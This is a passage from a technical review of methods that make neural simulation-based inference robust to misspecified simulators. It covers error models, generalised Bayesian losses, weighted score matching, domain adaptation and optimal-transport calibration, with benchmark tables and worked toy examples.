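| Method | Weibull: root-mean-square error | Weibull: coverage of 95% intervals | Time series: root-mean-square error | Time series: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPE | 1.01 | 0% | 0.49 | 100% |
| Robust NPE | 5.29 | 30% | 0.48 | 76% |
| Preconditioned NPE (ABC) | 0.46 | 17% | 0.07 | 15% |
| Preconditioned NPE (forest) | 0.40 | 19% | 0.14 | 50% |
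| Both (ABC) | 0.09 | 98% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Both (forest) | 0.07 | 85% | 0.02 | 98% |

Neither remedy was enough alone. On the Weibull problem, robust NPE without preconditioning had a larger average error than ordinary NPE.

The perfect coverage of ordinary NPE on the time series is misleading. The true noise level was 0.1 and the prior was uniform from 0 to 1. A network that returned this prior would have a bias of 0.40 and a root-mean-square error of 0.49, which are the reported figures. A likely reason is that about 3% of the parameter values drawn from the prior make the series grow exponentially. After standardisation, these few simulations leave all the others at almost the same point, so the network can't distinguish them.

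In the third example, Kelly and colleagues fitted tumor growth in four mice. The true parameters are unknown, so they measured the distance between simulated and observed growth curves. The combined method with forest weights had the smallest distance for three mice and tied for the smallest on the fourth, with distances from 0.30 to 0.43. Robust NPE alone had distances of 1.70 and 1.47 for two of the mice. With ABC weights, the combined method fitted two mice slightly worse than ordinary NPE did.

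### Learning the error from many observations

Robust NPE needs a new MCMC run for each observation, and a single observation reveals little about the error. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn the error from a large set of real observations whose parameters are unknown. They first train a neural likelihood $q(x \mid \theta)$ on simulations. They then assume Gaussian errors,

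$$p_\alpha(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, x, \Sigma_\alpha(\theta)\big),$$

and choose $\alpha$ to make the real observations $y_1, \dots, y_N$ as probable as possible:

$$\max_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \int\!\!\int p(\theta)\,q(x \mid \theta)\,p_\alpha(y_i \mid x, \theta)\,dx\,d\theta.$$

The local version lets the covariance $\Sigma_\alpha$ vary with the parameters, while the global version keeps it constant. The method trains a posterior network alongside the error model and uses draws from that network to estimate the integral. It then adds the learned error to the simulations and trains the posterior network on them. Training took roughly four times as long as ordinary NPE, but the network is amortised.

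O'Callaghan and colleagues used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations in their main tests. On the tumor-cell problem, about ten were enough for good coverage, though they describe the method as stable only above 100 observations.

The calibration score can be converted to the average coverage over all stated levels, which should be 50%. The table includes an epidemic simulator with no fault and a pendulum problem designed to make the method fail.

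| Problem | NPE | NPE trained with fixed noise | Learned error, local | Learned error, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor cells with necrosis | 6% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Epidemic with late reports | 5% | 59% | 55% | 63% |
| Pendulum with noisier data than assumed | 5% | 29% | 69% | 66% |
| Star spectra with a wrong prior | 21% | 1% | 51% | 52% |
| Epidemic, correct simulator | 52% | 72% | 63% | 71% |
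| Pendulum with unmodelled damping | 3% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

### Choosing the error model, and what it can hide

Users have to choose the form of the error, and the table shows how much this choice can matter. Fixed spike-and-slab noise worked well for the tumor and epidemic data but was overconfident for the noisy pendulum and nearly useless for the spectra. Learning the size of the error means users don't have to choose it, but they still have to assume the error is Gaussian and centered on zero. In *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood*, the prior on the adjustments was also crucial in practice. However, Ward and colleagues used the same settings for all their problems, and even an error model of the wrong form improved most of the estimates.

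An error model makes the posterior wider than necessary when the simulator is correct. On the correct epidemic simulator, both learned versions gave posteriors that were too wide, because it is hard to shrink the error covariance all the way to zero during training. On average, they gave the true parameters a log density 1.2 to 1.8 nats lower than ordinary NPE did. Stronger shrinkage could narrow the posteriors, but it made the method less robust on the tumor problem. Robust NPE's posteriors were only slightly too wide on correct simulators. If the slab probabilities show no fault, the user can avoid this extra width by applying the first network directly to the observation, with no extra computation.

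A flexible error term can also discard real information. In the example with measurements of 0.5 and 3.0, suppose the true value is 3 and the 0.5 measurement is faulty. The error model still gives the 3.0 measurement a 99% probability of being wrong, because values like 3.0 are uncommon under the prior. In the learned version, the error term can also absorb mistakes in the neural likelihood that are unrelated to the real data.

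The opposite mistake is to attribute a fault in the simulator to the parameters. In the damped pendulum example, the simulator has no damping, but the real swings shrink to 37% of their initial size over ten seconds. The data look much like data from an undamped pendulum with a smaller amplitude, so they may not appear unusual. An error centered on zero also can't represent a systematic loss of amplitude, and both learned versions were as overconfident as ordinary NPE. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that such cases need stronger information, like real observations with known parameters.

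## Limiting the influence of outlying data

Some statisticians change Bayes' rule itself, rather than keeping it and adding a model of the simulator's errors. They argue that updating on a wrong likelihood is a mistake, and they want an update in which no single bad data point can move the posterior far.

Suppose 100 values come from $\mathcal{N}(\theta, 1)$ with $\theta = 0$, the prior is nearly flat, and someone records a value near zero as 50. The posterior mean moves by 0.5 while the standard deviation stays at 0.1, so the true value is now five standard deviations from the mean. Kelly and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the KL divergence, which ordinary Bayesian inference in effect minimises. This divergence heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to data that were observed.

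Researchers usually study outliers with Huber's contamination model, named after the statistician Peter Huber:

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_\theta + \varepsilon\,Q.$$

A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from the simulator at the true parameters $\theta$, and the rest come from an arbitrary distribution $Q$. The aim is to recover $\theta$ despite the observations from $Q$.

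### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Generalised Bayesian inference defines the posterior for $n$ observations as

$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\{-\beta\,n\,L(\theta; x_{1:n})\}.$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly a parameter value fits the data, and $\beta > 0$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If $L$ is the average negative log-likelihood and $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With plenty of data, the posterior concentrates where the loss is smallest, and $\beta$ controls how tightly. ABC also fits this form, with a loss that depends on its distance and tolerance.

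Tempering keeps the same likelihood but raises it to the power $\beta$, so the posterior is proportional to $p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)^\beta$. For a Gaussian likelihood and a flat prior, this multiplies the posterior's width by $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ and leaves its center unchanged. In the example, $\beta = 0.16$ would put the true value within two widths of the center, but the posterior would be as wide as one based on only 16 values. Tempering reduces the influence of good and bad observations equally. Kelly and colleagues describe tests in which tempering synthetic and neural likelihoods was ineffective or even harmful.

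Tempering can still show how much a conclusion depends on the weight given to the data. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a single network that takes $\beta$ as an extra input, so users can try many values without further sampling. They obtained the training data in two ways:

- They reweighted ordinary simulations by $p(x \mid \theta)^{\beta-1}$, using a learned likelihood or ratio. For $\beta < 1$, this favors simulations that were improbable for their parameters.
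- They learned the gradient of the joint log density of parameters and data, then used it to generate new pairs from the tempered distribution.

On four benchmark problems, the network performed about as well as slower samplers, but did worse on harder problems and at extreme values of $\beta$. Sun and colleagues also applied the reweighted version to real recordings of neurons. The posteriors for eight parameters changed only modestly between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, whereas a Gaussian posterior dominated by the data would be about 4.5 times wider at $\beta = 0.1$ than at $\beta = 2$. Either the recordings only weakly constrain the individual parameters, or the network did not learn the full effect of $\beta$ in this application.

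Reweighting can't add simulations from regions the simulator never reaches, and Sun and colleagues expect it to offer limited robustness when the model is badly wrong. The network still has to extrapolate when the observation is unlike its training simulations.

Using a different loss can limit the influence of outliers more than tempering does. In 2023, Gao, Deistler and Macke introduced amortised cost estimation, which trains a network to predict the average distance between an observed data set and data simulated at $\theta$. MCMC then samples from the generalised posterior without running the simulator again. With a bounded distance such as the MMD, one outlier has a limited effect, but they gave no formal guarantee of robustness.

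### Weighted score matching

Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, supply such a guarantee. They train a neural likelihood $q(x \mid \theta)$ for a single observation, but they don't insert its density into Bayes' rule. They use its score, $u_\theta(x) = \nabla_x \log q(x \mid \theta)$, which gives the direction in which the log density rises as the data point moves, and how steeply. The ideal loss compares this with the score of the real data distribution $p^*$:

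$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*(x)}\big[w(x)^2\,\|u_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p^*(x)\|^2\big].$$

Nobody knows the real score, but integration by parts removes it, up to a constant that doesn't depend on $\theta$. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[w(x_i)^2\,\|u_\theta(x_i)\|^2 + 2\,\nabla_x \cdot \big(w(x_i)^2\,u_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The weight falls with distance from the bulk of the observations:

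$$w(x) = \big(1 + D(x)^2\big)^{-1/\zeta}.$$

Here $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the center of the observed data. Bharti and colleagues estimate the center and covariance with methods that resist outliers. A smaller $\zeta$ makes the weight fall faster.

The robustness comes entirely from the weight. For the Gaussian example, $u_\theta(x) = \theta - x$, and with $w = 1$ the loss is smallest at the ordinary mean. With $\zeta = 1$ and a weight of the right center and scale, the loss is smallest at

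$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big[w(x_i)^2\,x_i - (w^2)'(x_i)\big]}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The false value of 50 now moves the estimate by less than a millionth, compared with 0.5 for the mean. A false value of 3 moves it by less than 0.001, compared with 0.03 for the mean. The weight also reduces the influence of good values in the tails, so on clean data this estimate scatters about 1.8 times as widely as the mean.

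A neural likelihood is least reliable far from its training simulations. If most of the data resemble those simulations, down-weighting the outliers also reduces the effect of the network's errors on them.

### A posterior without MCMC

With an ordinary neural likelihood, sampling from this posterior still requires MCMC. Bharti and colleagues avoid it with a more restricted density model,

$$q(x \mid \theta) \propto \exp\{T(x)^\top \theta + b(x)\},$$

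where $T$ and $b$ are neural networks. The normalising constant is usually unknown, but it doesn't depend on $x$, so it disappears from the score. For the same reason, they can train the networks by score matching on simulations, without weights because simulations contain no outliers.

The score of this model is linear in $\theta$, which makes the loss quadratic. A Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma$ therefore gives a Gaussian posterior, whose covariance $\Sigma_n$ follows from

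$$\Sigma_n^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + 2\beta \sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^2\,\nabla T(x_i)\,\nabla T(x_i)^\top.$$

The mean has a similar formula. Users can change the data, the Gaussian prior, the weight or $\beta$ without retraining. However, the posterior must be Gaussian, and the log density must be linear in the parameters apart from its normalising constant.

### The robustness theorem

The theorem concerns a tiny amount of contamination at one point $y$. Let $P_n$ be the distribution that puts equal mass on each observation, and $\delta_y$ the distribution that puts all its mass on $y$. The posterior influence function is

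$$\mathrm{PIF}(y, \theta) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\pi\big(\theta \mid (1-\varepsilon)P_n + \varepsilon\,\delta_y\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

Bharti and colleagues call a posterior globally bias-robust if this function has a finite upper bound over all $\theta$ and $y$. They proved that the ordinary NLE posterior does not have this property, under a mild condition. The weighted score-matching posterior has it if

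- the weight and its gradient are bounded;
- the learned density is twice differentiable and meets some integrability conditions;
- its score grows no faster with $x$ than $1/w$ and $1/\|\nabla w^2\|$, and the sum of its second derivatives grows no faster than $1/w^2$;
- the prior is bounded, and its tails fall fast enough to offset any growth of these derivatives with $\theta$.

Users can check the conditions on the density for the network they have trained. Under standard conditions, mixture density networks satisfy them for $\zeta$ up to 2. For masked autoregressive flows, a common type of affine flow, the proof covers only $\zeta$ up to 1, so it does not cover $\zeta = 2$, the usual choice in earlier work on score matching.

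A finite bound can still be large, and the derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of outliers, not 10%. The theorem also treats the weight as fixed, but in practice users estimate its center and scale from the contaminated data. In an epidemic test, replacing robust estimates of the center and scale with the ordinary mean and covariance raised the mean squared error from 0.42 to 2.27.

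### Tests with contaminated data

In the main comparison, each data set had 100 values from the g-and-k distribution, whose four parameters control location, scale, skewness and tail weight. Bharti and colleagues subtracted 50 from about 10% of the values. They repeated the test 20 times with about 100,000 simulated values per method. The last column of the table compares each posterior with the NLE posterior for clean data.

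| Method | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% regions | Squared MMD from clean-data posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLE | 15.0 | 0% | 0.54 |
| Sequential NLE with adjustments | 3.8 | 0% | 0.49 |
| Amortised cost estimation | 4.6 | 85% | 0.24 |
| Weighted score matching, flow | 5.5 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Weighted score matching, closed form | 6.1 | 100% | 0.20 |

NLE overestimated the scale and underestimated the skewness. NLE with adjustment parameters had the smallest error, but its posteriors were too narrow and never covered the true values. With only 20 repeats, 100% coverage is consistent with the stated 95%. Inference took 5 seconds with the closed form, 163 with the flow and 390 with amortised cost estimation, including the time to choose $\beta$.

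The equal simulation budget favored score matching, which learns from single values and so could use 100,000 different parameter settings. Amortised cost estimation needs complete data sets of 100 values, so it had only 1,000 settings. The adjusted NLE had 500 settings in each of two rounds.

Two further tests used more realistic simulators. In the first, each data set held 100 epidemics, and in about 5% of these epidemics half the cases went unreported. NLE gave narrow posteriors far from the truth, while the posteriors from both versions of weighted score matching concentrated around it. The closed form took 1,312 seconds to train, compared with 92 for the flow. In the second test, about 10% of 100 radio recordings contained only noise from a faulty antenna, and the results were similar.

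Score matching uses only the local slope of the density, so it is largely insensitive to the relative heights of well-separated peaks. Bharti and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for likelihoods with such peaks. The method also requires continuous data.

### Correcting the summaries

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* obtains robustness without changing the trained NPE network. The method looks for the summary vector whose typical data best match the observed values:

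$$s^* = \arg\min_s\; \mathrm{MMD}^2\big[p(x_i \mid s)\,\|\,P_n\big],$$

where $p(x_i \mid s)$ is the distribution of a single observation in simulated data sets with summaries $s$. The NPE network then receives $s^*$ in place of the observed summaries.

To make the search fast, the method turns each observation into 512 bounded numbers, called random Fourier features, and uses their averages to approximate the MMD. A second network, trained on the existing simulations, predicts these averages from the summaries $s$. A standard optimiser then adjusts $s$ until the prediction matches the observed averages. Because the features are bounded, one outlier among 100 observations can change the averages only slightly.

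The paper proves that the KL divergence between the posteriors with and without contamination has a bounded derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$. This is a weak guarantee because the KL divergence usually grows with the square of the shift when shifts are small, so even the ordinary mean has a derivative of zero in the Gaussian example. An intermediate step of the proof is more informative because it bounds the rate at which $s^*$ itself moves, and this rate is unbounded for the ordinary mean.

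Each test data set had 100 observations, up to half of them contaminated. The method generally improved on ordinary NPE, including for simulated microscope images of proteins in which pure noise replaced some images. Its performance declined under heavy contamination, and its advantage shrank as the observations' dimension increased. Moderate outliers did more harm than extreme ones because the kernel gives almost no weight to points that are very far away.

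### Choosing the scale of the loss

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines the width of the posterior, but a general loss has no natural scale. The score-matching loss depends on the units of the data. Switching from meters to centimeters divides it by 10,000, so $\beta$ must increase by the same factor to give the same posterior.

In the Gaussian example, the weight described above gives a posterior width of about $1/\sqrt{\beta n}$, but the estimate scatters by $1.8/\sqrt{n}$. The two match at $\beta \approx 0.31$. With a wrong scale, such as $\beta = 1$, the 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 72% of the time, even on clean data.

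Bharti and colleagues choose $\beta$ with the bootstrap, which creates new data sets by resampling the observed values with replacement:

1. Find the parameter value $\hat\theta$ that minimises the loss on the observed data.
2. Draw 100 resampled data sets and compute the posterior for each one.
3. Count how often the 95% region contains $\hat\theta$.
4. Raise $\beta$ if this happens too often, lower it if not often enough, and repeat for 20 steps.

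The starting values ranged from $10^{-6}$ to 1, depending on the problem and the density model. In some runs of the closed-form version, numerical instability put $\hat\theta$ far from the truth, and the measured coverage stayed well below the target. Even when the procedure works, it can't correct for an error in $\hat\theta$ itself, because it matches the width to the scatter around $\hat\theta$.

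### A simulator that is wrong throughout

The contamination model assumes that most observations come from the simulator. If a faulty instrument adds 0.5 to all 100 values in the Gaussian example, no value is an outlier. The center of the weight also moves by 0.5, so every value keeps its weight and the posterior moves by the same amount. The bootstrap doesn't detect the shift. With the calibrated $\beta$, the 95% intervals would contain the true value only about a fifth of the time. Bharti and colleagues limit their claims to outliers and leave shifts in the whole distribution and incorrectly modeled dependence between data points to future work.

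A robust distance can still help with some faults of this kind. In the epidemic test of minimum-distance summaries, the contaminated series had late weekend reports. The method did better than ordinary NPE even when every series had this fault. In the main test, where up to half of the series had it, the method did worse than NPE trained on noisy simulations. The delay changes each series only slightly, so the best-matching summaries probably stayed close to the right ones. The theorem does not guarantee this for larger faults.

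These methods also need many comparable observations, because they identify outliers by comparing each one with the rest. The BOSS analysis had one galaxy survey, reduced to a single vector of summary statistics. With only one observation, the weight would be centered on that observation, which would get full weight however far it lay from the simulations.

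## Using real observations to close the gap

O'Callaghan and colleagues concluded that addressing faults like the pendulum's missing damping requires real observations with known parameters. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues had already taken this view in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (2024), where they treated simulator error as a learning problem. A network trained only on simulations can't use the information that real data contain about the simulator's errors.

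The methods differ mainly in what the user has to supply. Unlabelled observations, whose parameters are unknown, are the easiest to get. A calibration set pairs observations with independently measured parameters. It gives more information about the simulator's errors but is often expensive or impossible to collect. One recent method uses written notes about the conditions that produced the data.

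### Summaries that the simulator can match

A wrong simulator can still reproduce some features of the data. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train the summary network $h_\psi$ to find features of this kind. For an observed data set $y$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid h_\psi(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big[h_\psi(x)\,\|\,h_\psi(y)\big].$$

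The first term is the usual NPE loss. The second is the MMD between the simulated summaries and the observed one, so it penalises summaries that separate the observation from the simulations. Schmitt and colleagues also add an MMD penalty, but theirs pushes the simulated summaries towards a simple distribution so that unusual data are easier to detect.

In the Gaussian toy problem, the penalty would encourage the network to ignore the standard deviation, which carries no information about the parameters. If a mismatched feature does help to identify a parameter, the network has to discard that information and the posterior widens. With a very large $\lambda$, the network returns the same summary for every data set, and the posterior becomes the prior.

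Huang and colleagues tested the method on a population model and a random process used in finance. They trained on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 time series each. In the contaminated observed data, up to 20% of the series came from different parameter values. Over 100 runs, the method estimated the parameters more accurately than ordinary and robust NPE on contaminated data, and did about as well as ordinary NPE on clean data. But they chose $\lambda$ with extra data simulated at the true parameter values, which a real user would not have. They suggest using held-out data or checking the model's predictions instead.

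They also fitted a radio propagation model to 100 real measurements. The MMD between predicted and observed signals was 0.11 for ordinary NPE, 0.09 for robust NPE and 0.03 for their method. The true parameters are unknown, so this comparison measures only fit, and the paper's main scores do not include coverage. The method needs only one observed data set, but the user has to retrain the network for each new one.

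### Aligning whole distributions

With many unlabelled observations, a user can train one network for all of them. This is a form of domain adaptation, which adjusts a network trained on one kind of data to work on another. One version penalises the MMD between a batch of simulated summaries and a batch of real ones. An adversarial version adds a discriminator network that learns to distinguish real summaries from simulated ones, while the summary network learns to make them indistinguishable. Either way, the density estimator should receive summaries like those in its training data.

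The target data can also be simulated. *Bridging the Acoustic-Elastic Gap in Seismic Inversion via Robust Summary Statistics* trains on acoustic simulations of seismic waves, which take little compute, and adapts to a limited number of more realistic elastic simulations, which stand in for field data.

Matching the two distributions does not ensure that each real observation ends up next to simulations with the same parameters. Suppose $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the simulator returns $x = \theta$, and the real process returns $y = 2\theta$. Dividing $y$ by 2 corrects the data and gives values that are uniform between 0 and 1, like the simulations. The wrong correction $1 - y/2$ gives the same distribution, but it maps an observation from $\theta = 0.1$ to 0.9, which is the value the simulator returns for $\theta = 0.9$.

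Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to keep alignment from discarding information about the parameters. Their method, SPIN, trains a network $G_{sr}$ that makes simulated data look real and another, $G_{rs}$, that makes real data look simulated. A simulation that passes through both networks still has a known parameter, so they can add the loss

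$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[-\log q_\phi\big(\theta \mid G_{rs}(G_{sr}(x))\big)\big].$$

The entropy of the prior minus this loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the parameter and the translated data, so a low loss means the round trip has preserved the information that identifies $\theta$. The user applies $G_{rs}$ to a real observation and passes the result to the posterior network.

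The loss does not rule out the reversed correction in the example. If $G_{sr}$ also reverses the order, the round trip returns every simulation unchanged and the loss reaches its minimum. SPIN also penalizes the networks for altering data that already look right, which happens to favor the correct translation here. Jang and colleagues' theoretical result assumes that the translated simulations match the real data jointly with their parameters, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

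They compared SPIN with two alignment methods that Elsemüller and colleagues had tested systematically in 2025. Two of the four problems use real apparatus with known settings. One is a wind tunnel, where the task is to infer the position of a hatch from air pressure. The other is a light tunnel, where the task is to infer the color of a lamp and the dimming effect of two polarisers from photographs. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the posterior mean, in each problem's own units, and the average coverage over all stated levels, which should be 50%.

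| Problem | Score | NPE | MMD alignment | Adversarial alignment | SPIN without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with late reports | Error | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| | Coverage | 53% | 53% | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Damped pendulum | Error | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 24% | 28% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| Wind tunnel | Error | 7.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
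| | Coverage | 8% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Light tunnel | Error | 66 | 58 | 48 | 40 | 35 |
| | Coverage | 17% | 25% | 29% | 31% | 34% |

All the adapted networks improved on NPE for the last three problems, but their posteriors were still overconfident, severely in the wind tunnel. Smaller errors did not always mean better posteriors. On the pendulum, MMD alignment lowered the average log density of the true parameters from −50 to −90, although the results varied widely between training runs. In the wind tunnel, the information loss hardly changed the error but raised the average log density from −27 to −10. SPIN also needs enough unlabelled data to represent the real distribution, and its light tunnel results were sensitive to very small samples.

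Ordinary NPE worked well on the epidemic task without correction, although Ward and colleagues had found large errors on a similar task. This may be because they used hand-picked summaries, including a correlation that late reports distort, whereas a trained summary network may learn to ignore that correlation.

### Matching real data to simulations by transport

Some simulator faults cannot be detected from a single data set. Wehenkel and colleagues give the example of a sensor that measures $\theta$ correctly and a simulator that wrongly adds a constant offset $\lambda$. The simulator can reproduce the real data perfectly with the parameter $\theta - \lambda$, so it passes every test of fit, but the resulting estimates are off by $\lambda$. A few independent measurements of $\theta$ would reveal the offset.

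Such measurements exist in some fields. Doctors can measure a heart's output with an invasive procedure, for instance, and may want to estimate it in other patients from their pulse waves. The method of Wehenkel and colleagues, called RoPE (robust posterior estimation), uses a small calibration set of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary NPE network and its summary network $h$ on simulations.
2. Make a copy $g$ of the summary network. Fine-tune it until its summary of each real calibration observation is close to the average $h$-summary of simulations with the measured parameters.
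3. Simulate new data sets $x_1, \dots, x_{n_s}$ and match them to the $n_o$ real observations $y_1, \dots, y_{n_o}$ whose parameters are unknown.
4. For each real observation, average the neural posteriors of its matched simulations.

The matching in step 3 uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost. The cost $C_{ij}$ is the distance between $g(y_i)$ and $h(x_j)$. RoPE chooses nonnegative weights $P_{ij}$ that minimise

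$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i P_{ij}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{n_s}\Big] + \gamma \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

with total weight $1/n_o$ for each real observation. A large $\rho$ makes the transport balanced, so every simulation gets the same total weight. A larger $\gamma$ spreads each observation over more simulations. The posterior is then

$$\tilde{p}(\theta \mid y_i) = n_o \sum_j P_{ij}\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x_j).$$

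This formula assumes that once the simulated data are known, the real data give no further information about $\theta$. Robust NPE makes the same assumption about its error model.

### A three-point example

Suppose three simulations with parameters 0, 1 and 2 have summaries 0, 1 and 2, and their neural posteriors are narrow and correct. Three real observations also have true parameters 0, 1 and 2, but the real process adds 0.6 to each summary, and fine-tuning has not removed this shift.

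| True parameter | Real summary | Nearest simulation | Balanced transport, $\gamma$ near 0 | Weights on simulations 0, 1 and 2 with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.68, 0.30, 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.22, 0.48, 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.10, 0.22, 0.68 |

Choosing the nearest simulation gives the wrong answer for two of the three observations. Balanced transport has to use every simulation equally, and the pairing with the smallest total distance, 1.8, matches all three correctly. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the default that Wehenkel and colleagues recommend, the correct simulation still gets the most weight, and the weight on the other simulations widens the posterior. As $\gamma$ grows, all the weights approach one third and every posterior approaches the prior.

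The correction works because the true parameters of the real observations have the same spread as those of the simulations. If all three observations had the true value 2, they would share the summary 2.6, and balanced transport with any positive $\gamma$ would give each of them weights of one third, so the method would return the prior for all three. A smaller $\rho$ lets the transport drop some simulations, which helps when the prior is wrong.

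### Results with measured parameters

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on six problems, including the two tunnels, with 2,000 test observations for each. Even with very small calibration sets, it was the only method whose posteriors were consistently calibrated or slightly too wide, yet clearly narrower than the prior. Networks trained directly on the labelled data caught up as the calibration set grew, and sometimes gave the true parameters a higher log density than RoPE did, but they tended to stay overconfident. On the light tunnel, RoPE remained the best method even with more than 1,000 labelled examples.

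Transport without fine-tuning needs no measured parameters for the matching itself. It worked about as well as the full method on three problems but much worse on the pendulum and the light tunnel, where the simulator was further from reality. Fine-tuning without transport did badly on every problem except the epidemic, where ordinary NPE did best.

The method also assumes that the calibration data come from the same population as the test data. For instance, patients who undergo an invasive heart measurement are probably sicker than most people whose pulse doctors record. If the two groups hardly overlap, Wehenkel and colleagues expect the transport weights to become uniform and the posterior to return to the prior.

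RoPE needs a batch of test observations, and the posterior for one patient can change with the other patients in the batch. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, remove this dependence. Their method, FRISBI, sets $\rho = 0$, which gives each observation its own weights in closed form:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\{-\|g(y_i) - h(x_j)\|^2/\gamma\}}{\sum_k \exp\{-\|g(y_i) - h(x_k)\|^2/\gamma\}}.$$

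In the three-point example, this formula with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the first observation weights of 0.39, 0.59 and 0.02, so the wrong simulation gets the most weight. The formula does not force the observations to share the simulations equally, and the summary network has to remove the shift itself. FRISBI therefore trains $g$ on the calibration set and a larger set of unlabelled observations at the same time. It then trains a flow to return the averaged posterior directly, so users no longer need the simulations.

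Senouf and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled observations and calibration sets of 10, 50, 200 and 1,000. FRISBI assigned higher density to the true parameters than a version of RoPE that handled one test observation at a time. With the larger calibration sets, it also matched or beat a version of RoPE that handled the full test batch at once. However, FRISBI's posteriors became too wide as the calibration set grew. A method that used no labels failed completely when the simulator was badly wrong.

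Senouf and colleagues also estimated heart rate and cardiac output from the blood pressure of 350 hospital patients, with 200 labelled examples. FRISBI gave the best log density of all the methods, but they describe it as slightly overconfident, with a score that corresponds to an average coverage of more than 30%, where 50% is ideal. The labels were uncertain because some measurements may not line up in time with the pressure recordings.

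### Correcting the parameters as well as the data

The assumption behind RoPE fails if the simulator omits an effect of a parameter. Suppose the real data depend on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, but the simulated data depend only on $\theta_1$. If the prior treats the two parameters as independent, the posterior for $\theta_2$ given any simulated data is the same as the prior, and so is any average of these posteriors.

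Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, avoid this assumption by adding a correction to the parameters. Their method has three stages for a real observation $y$:

1. A learned transformation turns $y$ into data $\tilde{x}$ that resemble simulations.
2. The ordinary NPE network draws a parameter value $\theta_0$ from $q_\phi(\theta \mid \tilde{x})$.
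3. A second transformation moves $\theta_0$ to a corrected value, using $y$ as an input.

Both transformations use flow matching, which trains a network $u$ to output a velocity at each point along a path. For the parameters, training takes a calibration pair $(\theta_1, y)$, draws a starting value $\theta_0$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \big\|u(t, \theta_t, y) - (\theta_1 - \theta_0)\big\|^2\,dt, \qquad \theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1.$$

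Following the learned velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives the corrected draw. Flow matching usually starts from random noise. Ruhlmann and colleagues start from the simulated posterior because it should already be close to the correct one, which leaves less to learn from a few calibration pairs. They train both transformations together so that the parameter correction can compensate for errors in the data correction.

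The tests used 10 to 1,000 calibration pairs and usually 2,000 test observations. The flow-matching correction generally matched the true joint distribution of parameters and data better than RoPE or an NPE network pretrained on simulations and fine-tuned on the calibration pairs. On the damped pendulum, the fine-tuned network estimated the frequency well but often gave a narrow posterior around the wrong amplitude. The flow-matching correction recovered both frequency and amplitude more accurately, and its rank histograms came closer to uniform as the calibration set grew. On a Gaussian problem, RoPE had better rank histograms when there were few calibration pairs, but adding more did not improve them much.

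The correction may not work for observations unlike those in the calibration set. Both transformations are neural networks, so they have to extrapolate to such observations, and the posterior may again be narrow and in the wrong place.

### Notes about the conditions

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, point out that practitioners often lack measured parameters but do have text about the data. A psychologist keeps the instructions given to participants, and an epidemiologist has public health bulletins. MA-SBI encodes the text as a vector $z$ and trains a small network $\hat\delta(z)$ to predict how far the simulator's output is from the real data. It then subtracts the prediction before applying an ordinary NPE network:

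$$\tilde{q}(\theta \mid y, z) = q_\phi\big(\theta \mid y - \hat\delta(z)\big).$$

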